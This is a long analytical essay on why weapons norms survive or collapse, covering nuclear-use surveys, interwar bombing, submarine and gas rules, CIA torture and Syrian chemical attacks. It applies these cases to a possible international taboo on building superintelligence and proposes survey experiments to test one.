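Switching from a conventional weapon to a nuclear one lowered approval about five times as much as the better chance of success raised it. Respondents chose a non-nuclear strike with more moderate odds over a nuclear strike that was likely to succeed 76% of the time. Effectiveness also mattered less when the weapon carried a stigma, with a higher chance of success adding 0.27 points for a conventional strike, 0.15 for a nuclear one and 0.09 for a biological one.

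Fear of retaliation does not seem to explain the ranking. About 87% of respondents expected a counterattack after a conventional strike, and almost as many expected one after a chemical strike, yet respondents disliked the chemical strike much more. But the survey did not measure how severe they expected the counterattack to be, and people may expect far worse retaliation after a nuclear strike on China or Russia.

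Raising the described deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered ratings of a conventional strike by 0.72 points but of a nuclear strike by only 0.30, probably because respondents already assumed a nuclear strike would kill a great many people. Some of the apparent aversion to nuclear weapons themselves may therefore be aversion to casualties, fallout and other consequences that the scenario did not specify.

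Allison and colleagues found nuclear weapons more unpopular than chemical ones, the reverse of the 2023 result. They did not mention rogue states, which might account for the difference. In both studies, the aversion to both weapons mattered more than the gap between them, and it would be unwise to conclude much from which was more unpopular.

Their results are harder to reconcile with the Iran experiment, though respondents faced very different pressures in the two scenarios. Destroying one factory to help Japan is worth much less to most Americans than saving 20,000 American soldiers, and respondents in the conjoint study could always choose another weapon. Allison and colleagues accept that people might care more about effectiveness if the stakes were higher, for example after an attack on American territory. They also found no weapon that the public ruled out in every circumstance. Together,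 the experiments suggest a real norm that holds when the stakes are moderate but often fails when they are high.

UMass Amherst reported a survey by its Human Security Lab in which 83% of Americans said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area populated by civilians. That is hard to reconcile with 60% approving of one in Iran. The university also reported figures from the lab showing that 47% would permit nuclear use only in "limited and extreme circumstances" and 21% would never permit it. Carpenter, who directs the lab, thinks the results suggest that the taboo may be getting stronger. But one poll can't show a trend, and people who allow exceptions hold a norm rather than a taboo.

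Pelopidas and Egeland (2023), in *Thinking about What People Think about Nuclear Weapons*, argue that different kinds of survey measure different layers of opinion, each of them real. People who state a principle when asked about a law may set it aside when asked about soldiers who are about to die. Because governments draft treaties in the first frame of mind but fight wars in the second, a taboo on superintelligence could be popular enough to become law and still fail in a crisis.

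### Whether public opinion reaches officials

The usual objection to this research is that a few leaders and advisers, not the public, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and they may think differently. Earlier studies found large gaps between elite and public opinion, and strong aversion among elites to nuclear use even when it offered major military advantages. If leaders do think differently, the alarming survey results may be a poor guide to what a government would do.

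Smetana and colleagues tested whether officials respond to public opinion. Between October 2024 and January 2025 they surveyed 103 members of the British parliament, and 406 British and 420 American government employees in policy roles. Each participant imagined being the national security adviser and read a mock classified memo about a crisis. In one scenario, Iran had attacked military bases with missiles and nerve agents, killing at least 4,700 troops from the participant's country and 6,100 local civilians. The president or prime minister had publicly threatened a nuclear response before the attack.

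The adviser could recommend nuclear strikes, which had a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons, or conventional strikes, which had a moderate chance but would cause less collateral damage. Some participants read that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response to a chemical attack, and others read that 81% opposed it. In a separate scenario about a war between India and Pakistan, participants judged how likely India's leader was to prefer a nuclear response. They again saw a poll, which showed the Indian public either in favour or against.

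| Participants | Likely to advise nuclear use on Iran: public against | Public in favour | Think India's leader likely to prefer nuclear use: public against | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34% | 57% | 61% | 82% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% | 58% | 83% |
| British parliamentarians | 19% | 35% | 64% | 77% |

Public support raised willingness to advise a nuclear strike on Iran by 16 to 23 percentage points. The result for parliamentarians just missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = .054), probably because the sample was small. Similar experiments on conventional force had found effects of 15 to 19 points among Israeli legislators, British parliamentarians and American officers, so public support seems to matter about as much for nuclear strikes as for conventional force.

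When North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, public opinion mattered less. The increase was 9 to 11 points and statistically significant only among British government employees. Officials may feel that strategic demands matter more once another country has broken the taboo. A taboo on superintelligence could be just as hard to restore after a first breach.

The study has limits. It surveyed policy staff recruited through an online panel, not the people who sit in a president's crisis meetings. The 81 to 19 split in public opinion was also a strong signal, and real polls in a crisis would probably be closer. The earlier threat against Iran gave participants another reason to recommend nuclear use, because backing down would have made the leader look weak. Even so, more than a third of the American employees were likely to advise a nuclear strike when most of the public opposed it, which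 one would not expect of people who hold a taboo.

The India scenario is the most relevant to superintelligence because the officials used foreign public opinion to predict what a foreign government would do, and restraint in a trust dilemma depends on such predictions. Strong, visible public opposition to superintelligence in America might therefore make American restraint more believable to Chinese officials. Public opposition in China may not have the same effect on American officials, since Smetana and colleagues suggest that outsiders might see an undemocratic government as unresponsive to its public.

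### Opinion on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 64% of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Campaigners cite the figure as evidence that the public supports them. It probably reflects widespread unease, but it combines people who would never allow superintelligence with people who are waiting for proof of safety. Only the first group could be said to hold a taboo. As with the question about making nuclear strikes illegal, people could also state a principle without giving anything up.

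If the weakness claim is right, support for a ban will fall as a rival gets closer to building superintelligence. To test this, researchers could randomly divide Americans into three groups and tell one that China has stopped work on superintelligence, another that China is about five years away, and the third that China is about six months away. They would then ask everyone whether the United States should build it first. With about 400 people in each group, the study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points.

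If support for building superintelligence rose as China got closer, that would count against a taboo, but stigma might still be having an effect. People want more of almost any military technology when a rival is acquiring it. Other groups should therefore read the same story about a technology without a stigma, such as a new fighter aircraft. Suppose China's progress raised support for the aircraft by 30 points and support for superintelligence by 10. Stigma would then be offsetting much of the effect of China's progress, much as the stigma on biological weapons reduced the appeal of effectiveness in the conjoint study. If support for both rose by 30 points, the norm would offer no protection against a race.

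The researchers could also set the risk of losing control at 1%, 15% or 50%. Respondents who refuse to build superintelligence even when the risk is 1% and China is six months away from building it come close to holding a taboo. If refusals are common only at 50%, people are mostly worried about an accident, and a company that claimed to have solved the safety problem could win them over.

A further variation would test whether people see the race as a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. Respondents would read that experts put the chance of China keeping an agreement at 20%, 60% or 90%. If they see a trust dilemma, they should become more willing to hold back as the chance rises. If they see a prisoner's dilemma, most should want to build whatever the chance.

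Wording would matter more in surveys about superintelligence than in surveys about nuclear weapons, because most people can already picture a nuclear explosion. A survey could show half the respondents the word "superintelligence" and the other half a plain description of what the system does, such as designing medicines and planning military campaigns better than any human. If the first group disapproved much more, that would mean the word itself had acquired a stigma. Developers could then escape much of the disapproval by calling the system something else.

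Researchers should put the same questions to officials and show them a made-up poll to test whether public opposition changes their advice. A list experiment would also help, because an official who privately favours building a superintelligence may be unwilling to say so when asked directly.

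## Bombing and submarine rules between the world wars and their collapse

Survey respondents only imagine a war, but the governments of Europe entered a real one in September 1939 after accepting three rules: not to bomb civilians, not to sink merchant ships without warning, and not to use poison gas. The first two collapsed, while the rule on gas held on European battlefields. Because the same governments were fighting the same enemies in all three cases, comparing them can eliminate some explanations of why norms fail.

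### What governments had agreed

Lawyers from six countries met in The Hague in the winter of 1922–23 to draft rules for radio and aircraft in wartime. The air chapter of the Commission of Jurists' *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923) would have banned bombing meant to terrorise civilians and limited bombers to military objectives such as troops, depots, arms factories and railways used for military purposes. Crews would have had to spare any target they could not hit without bombing the surrounding population indiscriminately. Close to the fighting on land, however, aircraft could bomb a town if there was good reason to think it held enough troops to justify the danger to civilians.

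The draft never became binding. In 1930 a British minister told Parliament that not all the powers concerned had agreed to it (Hansard, 1930). According to the Peace Palace Library's *Air Warfare and International Law*, all the major powers criticised it as unrealistic.

The submarine rule had much firmer support. It came from Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930. According to Papers Past's *Protocol Signed*, a 1936 newspaper report, a warship could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Under the wording quoted in *Submarine and Place of Safety*, lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather allowed it and land or another ship was near. Article 22 had no expiry date. The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan reaffirmed it in a protocol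 of 6 November 1936, and Germany joined seventeen days later. By early 1939 more than forty states had accepted it, according to the list of parties in the UK Government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*.

There was no treaty on bombing, so on 1 September, the day Germany invaded Poland, Roosevelt (1939) asked each government to pledge publicly that its forces would "in no event, and under no circumstances" bomb civilians or unfortified cities. But he said each pledge would depend on the government's opponents doing the same.

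Hitler agreed "unconditionally", according to Papers Past's *Air Bombing*. The British Government (1939) replied jointly with France on 3 September that they had ordered their commanders to bombard only "strictly military objectives in the narrowest sense of the word". They also promised to obey the submarine protocol and the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas, but reserved the right to act as they saw fit if Germany broke any of these restrictions.

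### Submarines: from the *Athenia* to Pearl Harbor

The German submarine U-30 broke the rule a few hours after Britain declared war, when it torpedoed the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. Its captain told his superiors that he had mistaken the liner for an armed merchant cruiser, which would have been a lawful target. Sanger adds that the captain sank two more ships on the same patrol while scrupulously following the protocol. The German government denied responsibility, and the submarine command left the sinking out of its war diary. A Nuremberg prosecutor later cited the omission as part of a cover-up, according to the notes to the Harvard Law School Library's *Extract from the War Diary of the Chief of U Boats* (1939).

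Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, testified that his captains began the war under an ordinance taken almost literally from the protocol, according to the International Military Tribunal, the court that tried German leaders at Nuremberg. The navy then loosened the rule one exception at a time:

- By the end of September 1939, Hitler had set out several conditions under which captains could attack merchant ships without warning.
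- On 1 October the British Admiralty announced that it had told merchant ships to ram submarines if possible. It had also told them to report the position of any submarine they saw, which, the International Military Tribunal noted, made them part of naval intelligence.
- On 4 October German captains received permission to attack any enemy merchant ship that was clearly armed, and a larger area in which they could attack any ship sailing without lights. Only the day before, the U-boat Archive's *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log* had noted a message from U-35 that the entire crew of a Greek steamer it had sunk was safe on board.
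- On 17 October the naval staff allowed attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships except passenger liners, on the grounds that any of them might try to ram.
- In August 1940 Germany declared a total blockade of Britain and threatened to sink neutral ships in the surrounding waters too.

A legal argument supported most of these steps. The protocol let a warship sink a merchant ship that resisted, and British ships now had orders to resist. The British orders were a reasonable response to the *Athenia*, and the German orders could be presented as a reasonable response to the British ones. Within seven weeks the exception for resistance covered nearly every British cargo ship.

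The United States abandoned the submarine rule within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded its Asiatic Fleet, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare two hours after the first strike, according to the Naval Submarine League. Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, sent a similar order to the whole navy at 5:52 p.m. Washington time. The right of civilian ships to cross the oceans freely had been a principle of American foreign policy since the country's founding, according to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, and German submarine attacks had helped bring America into the First World War. Anger over Pearl Harbor cannot fully explain the decision, because senior officers had been planning the change before the attack, while lawyers were still debating the navy's instructions.

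The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg found that Dönitz had violated the protocol by having neutral ships sunk without warning and by forbidding rescue, but it did not hold him guilty over armed British merchant ships. It said it did not base his sentence on the submarine offences because in May 1940 the British had ordered the sinking of all vessels in the Skagerrak, the strait between Norway and Denmark, and the American navy had fought an unrestricted submarine campaign in the Pacific from its first day at war.

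### Bombing: from Warsaw to the directive of February 1942

The bombing pledges failed first in Poland. In mid-September 1939 Hitler's headquarters announced that German forces would bombard open towns there, which The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939) called Germany's "delayed but definitive answer" to Roosevelt. The President renewed his plea in *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*, writing that he was deeply shocked. On 25 September hundreds of German aircraft bombed Warsaw, and the city surrendered within days. Germany could argue that Warsaw was a defended city under siege, and the Hague draft had been lenient about bombing towns close to the fighting.

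Germany and Britain, meanwhile, did not bomb each other's cities for the first eight months of the war. British bombers attacked warships and dropped leaflets. On 10 May 1940, when Germany invaded France and the Low Countries, German aircraft bombed their own city of Freiburg by mistake, and the German government blamed its enemies. Four days later, while officers were negotiating the surrender of Rotterdam, German bombers destroyed the city's centre and killed more than 800 people.

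On 15 May the British War Cabinet authorised attacks on industrial targets east of the Rhine, and about a hundred bombers set out for the Ruhr that night. The bombing of Rotterdam made the decision easier to defend, but ministers had been discussing such raids for days and wanted to relieve the pressure on France. They still told crews to aim at oil plants and railways.

The remaining limits on bombing disappeared gradually. German bombs fell on central London on 24 August 1940, probably by accident. The British bombed Berlin the next night, and Germany began its sustained attack on London on 7 September. In December, after a German raid had devastated Coventry, British crews attacked the centre of Mannheim. In August 1941 a British study of aerial photographs found that only one in four of the crews who claimed to have hit their targets in Germany had come within five miles of them. The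 air force could not obey a rule that required it to hit particular factories at night. On 14 February 1942 a new directive told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of enemy civilians, especially industrial workers. The historian Overy puts the number of European civilians killed by bombing in the whole war at around 600,000.

### Gas: prepared but not used

No belligerent in Europe regularly used gas on the battlefield, although there were a few isolated or disputed incidents. Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers but did not use gas against enemy armies that could retaliate. Both sides kept large stocks. In the summer of 1940, the British planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on British beaches, despite having promised the previous September not to use gas. Germany never invaded, so nobody knows whether Britain would have broken its promise.

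In July 1944 Churchill asked his military staff for a cold-blooded assessment of using gas against Germany. They advised against it because it would not be decisive and would invite retaliation. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, though German leaders could not be sure of the Allies' lack. Germany did not use them even in 1945, when the regime faced destruction.

This restraint cannot have come from moral belief in any ordinary sense, since the German leadership was committing genocide at the time. It is therefore better evidence for a rationalist account than for a taboo. A rationalist account explains restraint by the drawbacks of using a weapon and the expected retaliation. The case also shows that a government can be totally defeated without using a forbidden weapon, although by 1945 the German air force had few means left to deliver one.

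### Why the strongest text did not help

Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, found that the clarity, durability and breadth of agreement behind the three rules did not predict which rule governments would keep. Governments broke the submarine protocol even though it was well made.

| | Bombing civilians | Sinking merchant ships without warning | Poison gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Low: governments disagreed about what counted as a military objective | High: a set procedure with two exceptions | High: no first use |
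| Durability | Little tested before 1939 | Failed in the First World War, restored in 1930 and 1936 | Failed in the First World War, restored in 1925; Italy broke it in Ethiopia |
| Agreement in 1939 | Pledges, but no treaty | More than forty states, including all the main naval powers | Most of Europe; the United States and Japan had not ratified |
| Outcome in Europe | Collapsed by stages, 1939–42 | Collapsed within months | Mostly held |

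The bombing rule was weak by every measure, so its failure is unsurprising. The submarine rule's failure is harder to explain, because that rule was at least as clear as the gas rule and had wider support. American conduct is especially hard to explain if treaties strongly constrain states, because the United States broke the submarine protocol after signing it but followed the gas rule, which it had never ratified.

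Realists would instead explain the collapse by military advantage, and this fits submarines well. Germany could not match the British surface fleet, and Britain depended on imports. A submarine that surfaced to search a ship gave up its main protection, and it had no room for the people it was supposed to save. The United States had a similar opportunity against Japan, an island country that relied on shipping.

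The realist explanation fits bombing less well. After the fall of France, Britain had few other ways to strike Germany, but its own studies showed that its bombers were missing their targets. The government could have used more of the bombers to protect convoys from submarines, which might have done more good. Realists can say that Britain bombed cities because it believed this would work, but then they need to explain why it believed that.

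Legro's own answer is organizational culture, the beliefs an armed service holds about how to fight. *Cooperation under Fire* (Legro 1995) draws on documents from Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union to argue that military cultures shaped what states wanted. The Royal Air Force had been an independent service since 1918, and its leaders believed that bombers could win a war by destroying industry and morale. German naval officers thought of the submarine as a weapon against trade. Most armies, by contrast, found gas a nuisance that slowed their own troops, so few generals asked for permission to use it.

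Legro's argument explains Britain's bombing in 1940 better than the other accounts do. British leaders thought that Germany had the stronger bomber force and that London was an easy target, so fear of retaliation should have held them back, yet Britain began the raids on the enemy's industrial heartland. But the disaster in France may have mattered more than the air force's beliefs, and a military's culture depends partly on its circumstances. A navy without a large surface fleet has good reason to value submarines, and Price and Tannenwald would attribute some of the armies' distaste for gas to the stigma that had already kept it out of ordinary planning. The American navy's conduct is even harder for Legro to explain. It had regarded unrestricted submarine warfare with horror a generation earlier and had trained its submarines mainly to attack warships, but it adopted the practice within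 hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

### Reciprocity and the ability to retaliate

James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, thinks laws of war work when the parties enforce them on each other. He writes in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) that actors follow rules because they believe it is in their interest. To test this, Morrow and Jo (2006) built a dataset on twentieth-century wars between states. They rated each side's compliance toward each enemy on nine issues, so Germany's treatment of British prisoners and Britain's treatment of German prisoners are separate observations.

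*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) finds reciprocity between enemies, which is stronger when both have ratified the relevant treaty. Treaties seem to strengthen reciprocity by clarifying what counts as a violation. Democracies that ratify are more likely to comply, but ratification makes no difference to the behaviour of non-democracies. Selection may explain part of the difference for democracies, because a government that already intends to obey a treaty is more willing to ratify it. Morrow interprets ratification by a democracy as a signal of what it intends to do.

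His later book, *Order within anarchy*, adds that violations tend to come early in a war and that compliance varies with how easily individuals can break the rule. Both findings fit 1939. A single submarine captain could sink the *Athenia* on the first day, and a lost bomber crew could hit a city its government had meant to spare. Gas, by contrast, stayed in depots, and firing it required orders from above.

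Morrow's favourite example is that Germany treated Western prisoners far better than Soviet ones. According to New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*, he argues that this was because the Western powers had ratified the relevant treaties and the Soviet Union had not. But Nazi racial ideology would have produced much the same difference, so the example supports his argument less than it seems to.

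Reciprocity alone can't explain why only the gas rule held, because Britain and France had made all three promises conditional on German behaviour. But the threat of retaliation varied. Britain could not punish submarine warfare in kind, since Germany had few merchant ships at sea. Either side could have gassed or bombed the other's cities, and Britain and Germany's eight months of restraint in bombing each other, even as Germany bombed Warsaw, suggest that the threat of bombing worked for a time. It failed partly because bombing varied in scale and could kill civilians by accident. A raid on a railway yard killed people in nearby houses, and a government could treat such an accident as deliberate escalation. Gas was rarely used by accident or on a small scale, so there were few incidents that could prompt retaliation.

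This partly supports the idea that clarity helps norms survive, despite Legro's negative result. The submarine protocol was precisely worded, but a captain looking through a periscope could not always tell whether a ship was armed, and his government could plausibly claim that it was. It may help a norm survive if both sides can tell when somebody has broken it, which a well-drafted text does not guarantee.

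### From using a weapon to building one

The three rules differed in several ways at once, so more than one theory can explain what happened to them. Counting each government's decisions separately adds less evidence than it seems to, because the governments were reacting to each other. The comparison is better at refuting general claims. It shows that some restraints survive a total war, and that governments can break a rule even when it is precise and nearly everyone has signed it.

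All three rules allowed governments to build the weapons in peacetime, and stocks of gas helped make the threat of retaliation believable. The nearest interwar equivalent to a ban on building was the Treaty of Versailles's ban on submarines, which applied only to Germany. The German navy kept its designers in practice through a firm in the Netherlands, and in 1935 Britain agreed to let Germany build submarines again. We can learn little from that ban about one that rivals accept equally, because Germany had never wanted it.

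Some of the wartime mechanisms could also operate in peacetime. A company might justify training a more capable AI system by claiming that a rival had already done so, as the German navy justified each new order by British conduct. Legro's argument also implies that a company whose staff believe in building superintelligence would look for exceptions. But governments at peace would have more time to investigate a suspected breach than the British cabinet had in May 1940, and they could send inspectors, whom no country at war would have let in. If Morrow's finding about non-democracies also holds in peacetime, American officials would have little reason to trust a Chinese signature without those inspections.

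## Torture after 2001 and chemical weapons in Syria

The interwar rules on bombing and submarines failed in a world war. The norms against torture and chemical weapons had stronger legal support, but governments broke both even in smaller conflicts. *Breaking the Ban?* (Schmidt and Sikkink 2019) reports that more than 120 countries had ratified the United Nations Convention against Torture by 2000. The convention allows no exceptions, even in wartime. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now covers nearly every state.

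Writers who say that a norm has "failed" may mean that it has been breached, has eroded or has died. A breach is an act that violates the norm. A norm erodes when it comes to forbid less or when fewer people object to breaches. Frequent breaches don't necessarily erode a norm; burglars breach the norm against theft every day without weakening it. A norm is dead when nobody appeals to it any more and governments need no excuse for violating it.

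### The American torture programme

On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, and a week later somebody began posting anthrax to journalists and senators. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who later chaired the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, recalled that the country expected further attacks and that politicians and the public urged the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to do whatever it could to stop them. On 17 September President Bush authorized the agency to capture and detain people who posed a serious threat. His order did not mention interrogation, according to the committee's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014).

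Within months, CIA lawyers were considering whether officers who tortured a prisoner could escape prosecution by arguing that they had saved lives. In March 2002 the agency expected to capture Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior member of al-Qaeda. It decided to hold him secretly abroad, partly because it would have had to declare him to the Red Cross if it held him at an American military base. Two contract psychologists then drew up a list of interrogation methods taken from an Air Force school that prepares American troops for capture by countries that ignore the Geneva Conventions, so the CIA was copying treatment that its own government associated with lawless enemies.

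The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued two opinions on 1 August 2002. In one, its lawyers defined torture so narrowly that physical pain counted only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. They added that necessity or self-defence might excuse an interrogator who broke the law. In the other, they approved ten interrogation techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah. Government lawyers also claimed in this period that the Geneva Conventions did not apply to the war in Afghanistan and that the president could override the ban on torture. Schmidt and Sikkink point out that this last claim contradicts the rule that the ban has no exceptions.

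The CIA called its methods "enhanced interrogation techniques". Interrogators slapped prisoners, slammed them against walls, put them in ice water baths and kept them awake for up to 180 hours, usually standing or in painful positions. They waterboarded three prisoners, or subjected them to simulated drowning, according to WBAI's *Torture Report*. An internal CIA record described the waterboarding of one of them, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, as "a series of near drownings". The Senate committee counted at least 119 detainees and found that the agency had used the techniques on at least 39. At least 26 of the 119 did not meet the legal standard for detention. One man died in November 2002, apparently of cold, after guards left him half naked and chained to a concrete floor.

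The committee said that seven of the 39 detainees produced no intelligence in custody, and it rejected the CIA's 20 most prominent examples of success. The agency disputed the committee's judgment on all but two of these examples, Fortune (2014) reported, and its director, John Brennan, said the interrogations had produced useful intelligence. Even if the committee is right, officials believed at the time that the techniques would work. The great powers that broke the bans on gas and aerial bombing a century ago also overestimated what they would gain.

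### Exposure and reversal

Photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a military prison in Iraq, became public in April 2004, and newspapers obtained the legal memoranda soon after. The Office of Legal Counsel withdrew them that year. The government still insisted that the United States did not torture. In December 2005 Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act, which banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment and held the military, but not the CIA, to the Army's interrogation manual. The act also gave officials retroactive immunity.

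The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the CIA's secret prison programme had effectively ended by 2006 because of press reports, legal worries and the loss of foreign help. Exposure or pressure from host governments had forced the CIA to move its detainees out of every host country but one. When Bush acknowledged the programme in September 2006, 117 of the 119 known detainees had already entered CIA custody. Interrogators still used some of the techniques until late 2007. In February 2008 Congress voted to apply the Army manual's limits to the CIA too, but Bush vetoed the bill.

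In January 2009, President Obama issued an executive order requiring the CIA to follow the manual. Feinstein warned in 2014 that a later president could cancel the order "with the stroke of a pen", and in 2015 Congress wrote the restriction into law. President Trump promised during his 2016 campaign to bring back waterboarding and worse, but by early 2019 his government had not done so. Schmidt and Sikkink attribute this largely to opposition from the armed forces and the foreign policy establishment. The law and the professions that had to apply it therefore provided some protection against a president who openly rejected the norm.

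### Norm regress and the reply to it

The standard model of how norms develop, by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, ends with internalisation, when people obey a norm without thinking about it. McKeown (2007), in *Norm regress*, added stages in which an internalised norm weakens. He argues that members of the Bush administration acted as "norm revisionists" who presented torture as a necessary tool in the war on terror. Once their arguments and policies had made torture seem normal, Americans widely accepted it as useful against their enemies, and the norm against torture entered a crisis of legitimacy in the United States. In the last stage, the crisis would spread abroad. McKeown did not think this had happened by 2007, but he warned that further torture by liberal states might cause it.

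In a later article he compared the revisionists to the campaigners against landmines, who had persuaded governments to treat a military question as a humanitarian one. The Bush administration did the reverse with torture. A government that wanted to escape a taboo on superintelligence could copy this method by presenting the technology as a matter of national defence and the taboo as suitable only for safer times.

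Polls support McKeown's argument about the United States. Schmidt and Sikkink agree that public opinion there moved in favour of torture after 2001, and the philosopher Christopher Kutz writes in Ethics & International Affairs' *How Norms Die* (2014) that the norm against torture is probably dead in the country. Charli Carpenter objects in Duck of Minerva's *Death to Norms* (2012) that American opinion is the wrong test. The norm helps define which states count as civilised, so the reactions of other governments matter most, and McKeown had little evidence on those. Carpenter adds that a violation by the United States might damage American moral authority and leave the norm intact.

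Others reply to McKeown that secrecy, euphemism and reversal are signs that a norm still affects behaviour, because a government that thought torture acceptable would not have needed a network of hidden prisons. In July 2003, according to an internal CIA email, the White House was "extremely concerned" that Secretary of State Colin Powell would "blow his stack" if he learned what was going on. When Bush issued a routine statement that summer for the United Nations day in support of torture victims, CIA officials took it seriously enough to ask whether the White House still backed the programme.

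Even if officials kept torture secret only because they feared prison, the norm still made torture risky, because states had written it into criminal law. The euphemism is harder to interpret. In *But we don't call it 'torture'!*, Birdsall (2016) argues that the United States disputed the norm's content but not its validity, since officials claimed only that their methods fell outside it. Schmidt and Sikkink call this a disguise for "covert validity contestation", a hidden attack on the norm itself. The memoranda support their view, because a lawyer who believed the methods were not torture would not have needed to argue that a president could authorise torture.

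These signs show that the norm affected how the United States tortured, but not how many people it protected. Without the norm, the CIA might have used the techniques on hundreds of prisoners. The norm still did not protect the 39 prisoners who were subjected to them.

### Whether other states followed

Schmidt and Sikkink looked for damage to the norm against torture outside the United States, using leaked American diplomatic cables, treaty records and torture scores for 202 countries between 1981 and 2011. No state withdrew from the three main torture treaties. The number of countries with standing invitations to United Nations human rights investigators rose from 2 in 1999 to 117 in 2017. The average torture score worsened mainly in the 1980s, when the United States was supporting the norm, and was roughly flat after 2000.

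Several allies made cooperation with America harder. Dutch ministers feared that a prisoner taken by their special forces might end up at Guantanamo Bay, which delayed a Dutch deployment to Afghanistan for nearly two and a half years. Finland put off ratifying an extradition treaty. An Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence for kidnapping a man in Milan and sending him to Egypt, where he was tortured. Schmidt and Sikkink found that resistance was strongest where officials thought courts or voters might hold them responsible.

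Torture scores worsened after 2001 among the forty governments that actively helped the CIA, for example by hosting a secret prison or torturing a captive on its behalf. Before then, their scores did not differ significantly from those of other countries. The democracies among them did not get worse. Schmidt and Sikkink think the other governments took collaboration as permission to torture. They consider closer monitoring a less likely explanation, but they cannot rule out every alternative. Ethiopia and Kenya, for instance, were dealing with armed conflict in and around Somalia, which could have led them to torture more as well as to work with the CIA.

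Some governments also borrowed the American vocabulary. Sudan used the concept of "illegal combatants" to justify its conduct. After a coup attempt in Comoros, an island state in the Indian Ocean, the authorities said they had used "enhanced interrogation techniques" on their prisoners. Other countries that torture, including China, Iran and Syria, attacked the United States for hypocrisy. In doing so, they publicly upheld the norm against torture while breaking it themselves. Schmidt and Sikkink conclude that American policy damaged the norm but that the norm is not dying.

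### Chemical weapons in Syria

The Syrian government broke the chemical weapons norm more often and with much less legal argument. The New Arab reported that the first recorded attack came in Homs in late 2012. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus in the Ghouta area. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to more than 1,400. President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line" a year earlier, and now threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's protector, then negotiated an alternative with the United States. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that autumn and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, reported in January 2016 that the declared stock had been destroyed.

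Schneider and Lütkefend (2019), in *Nowhere to Hide*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, confirmed at least 336 chemical attacks over the course of the war. GPPi attributes about 98% of them to Assad's government and the rest to the Islamic State group. It dates about 90% of them, or roughly 300, to after Ghouta, the episode that was supposed to have led to Syria's disarmament. The researchers had dismissed another 162 reports, according to Gizmodo's *More Than 300 Chemical Weapons Attacks in Syria*. By May 2020 GPPi had substantiated 349 of 519 reports.

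In 89% of the incidents the weapon was an improvised chlorine munition. The treaty could not take chlorine away because countries need it to purify water. Chlorine is less deadly than sarin, so disarmament may have saved lives by removing most of the nerve agent, but the government could still make banned weapons from the chlorine it was allowed to keep. An AI treaty could leave a similar gap if it closed a superintelligence project but let the project's owner keep the chips for commercial work.

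Schneider and Lütkefend describe the chemical attacks as part of a wider strategy of punishing civilians in rebel areas, closely tied to conventional bombing. If so, Syrian commanders treated gas as one weapon among several rather than as taboo. Yet the government denied every attack. Price thought such denials in 2013 were reinforcing the taboo, but about nine-tenths of the attacks came later. Denial allowed the norm to survive in governments' statements while chlorine continued to kill Syrians.

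Official investigators have blamed the government for far fewer attacks than GPPi has. A joint body of the United Nations and the OPCW held it responsible for several chlorine attacks and for the sarin that killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed the body's renewal later that year. OPCW members responded in 2018 by giving the organisation power to assign blame itself, and by January 2023 its team had attributed five attacks to Syrian forces. The totals are compatible because the OPCW studied a small number of incidents in detail, while GPPi tried to count them all.

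The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack. A year later, after a chlorine attack in Douma killed 43 people, American, British and French forces struck three sites connected with the chemical programme. Chemical attacks continued after the first strike. Credible reports of them became rare after the second strike, but by then the government had recaptured the suburbs of Damascus and had less reason to use gas, so it is hard to know whether the missiles deterred it.

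### After Assad, and in Ukraine

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government promised to cooperate with the OPCW, whose experts began visiting sites in March 2025. The organisation estimated that more than a hundred places might have been connected with the chemical programme, several times the number Assad declared. Inspectors had worked in Syria for over ten years, but they depended on the cooperation of a government that had joined the treaty to avoid being bombed. They repeatedly said that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but did not learn how incomplete.

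In May 2024 the United States accused Russian forces in Ukraine of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and of using tear gas to drive soldiers out of trenches. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but the Convention forbids it as a method of warfare. The OPCW confirmed in late 2024 and again in 2025 that samples from the front contained CS, a common tear gas, but did not say who had used it. Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in July 2025 that Russian use had become widespread. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons.

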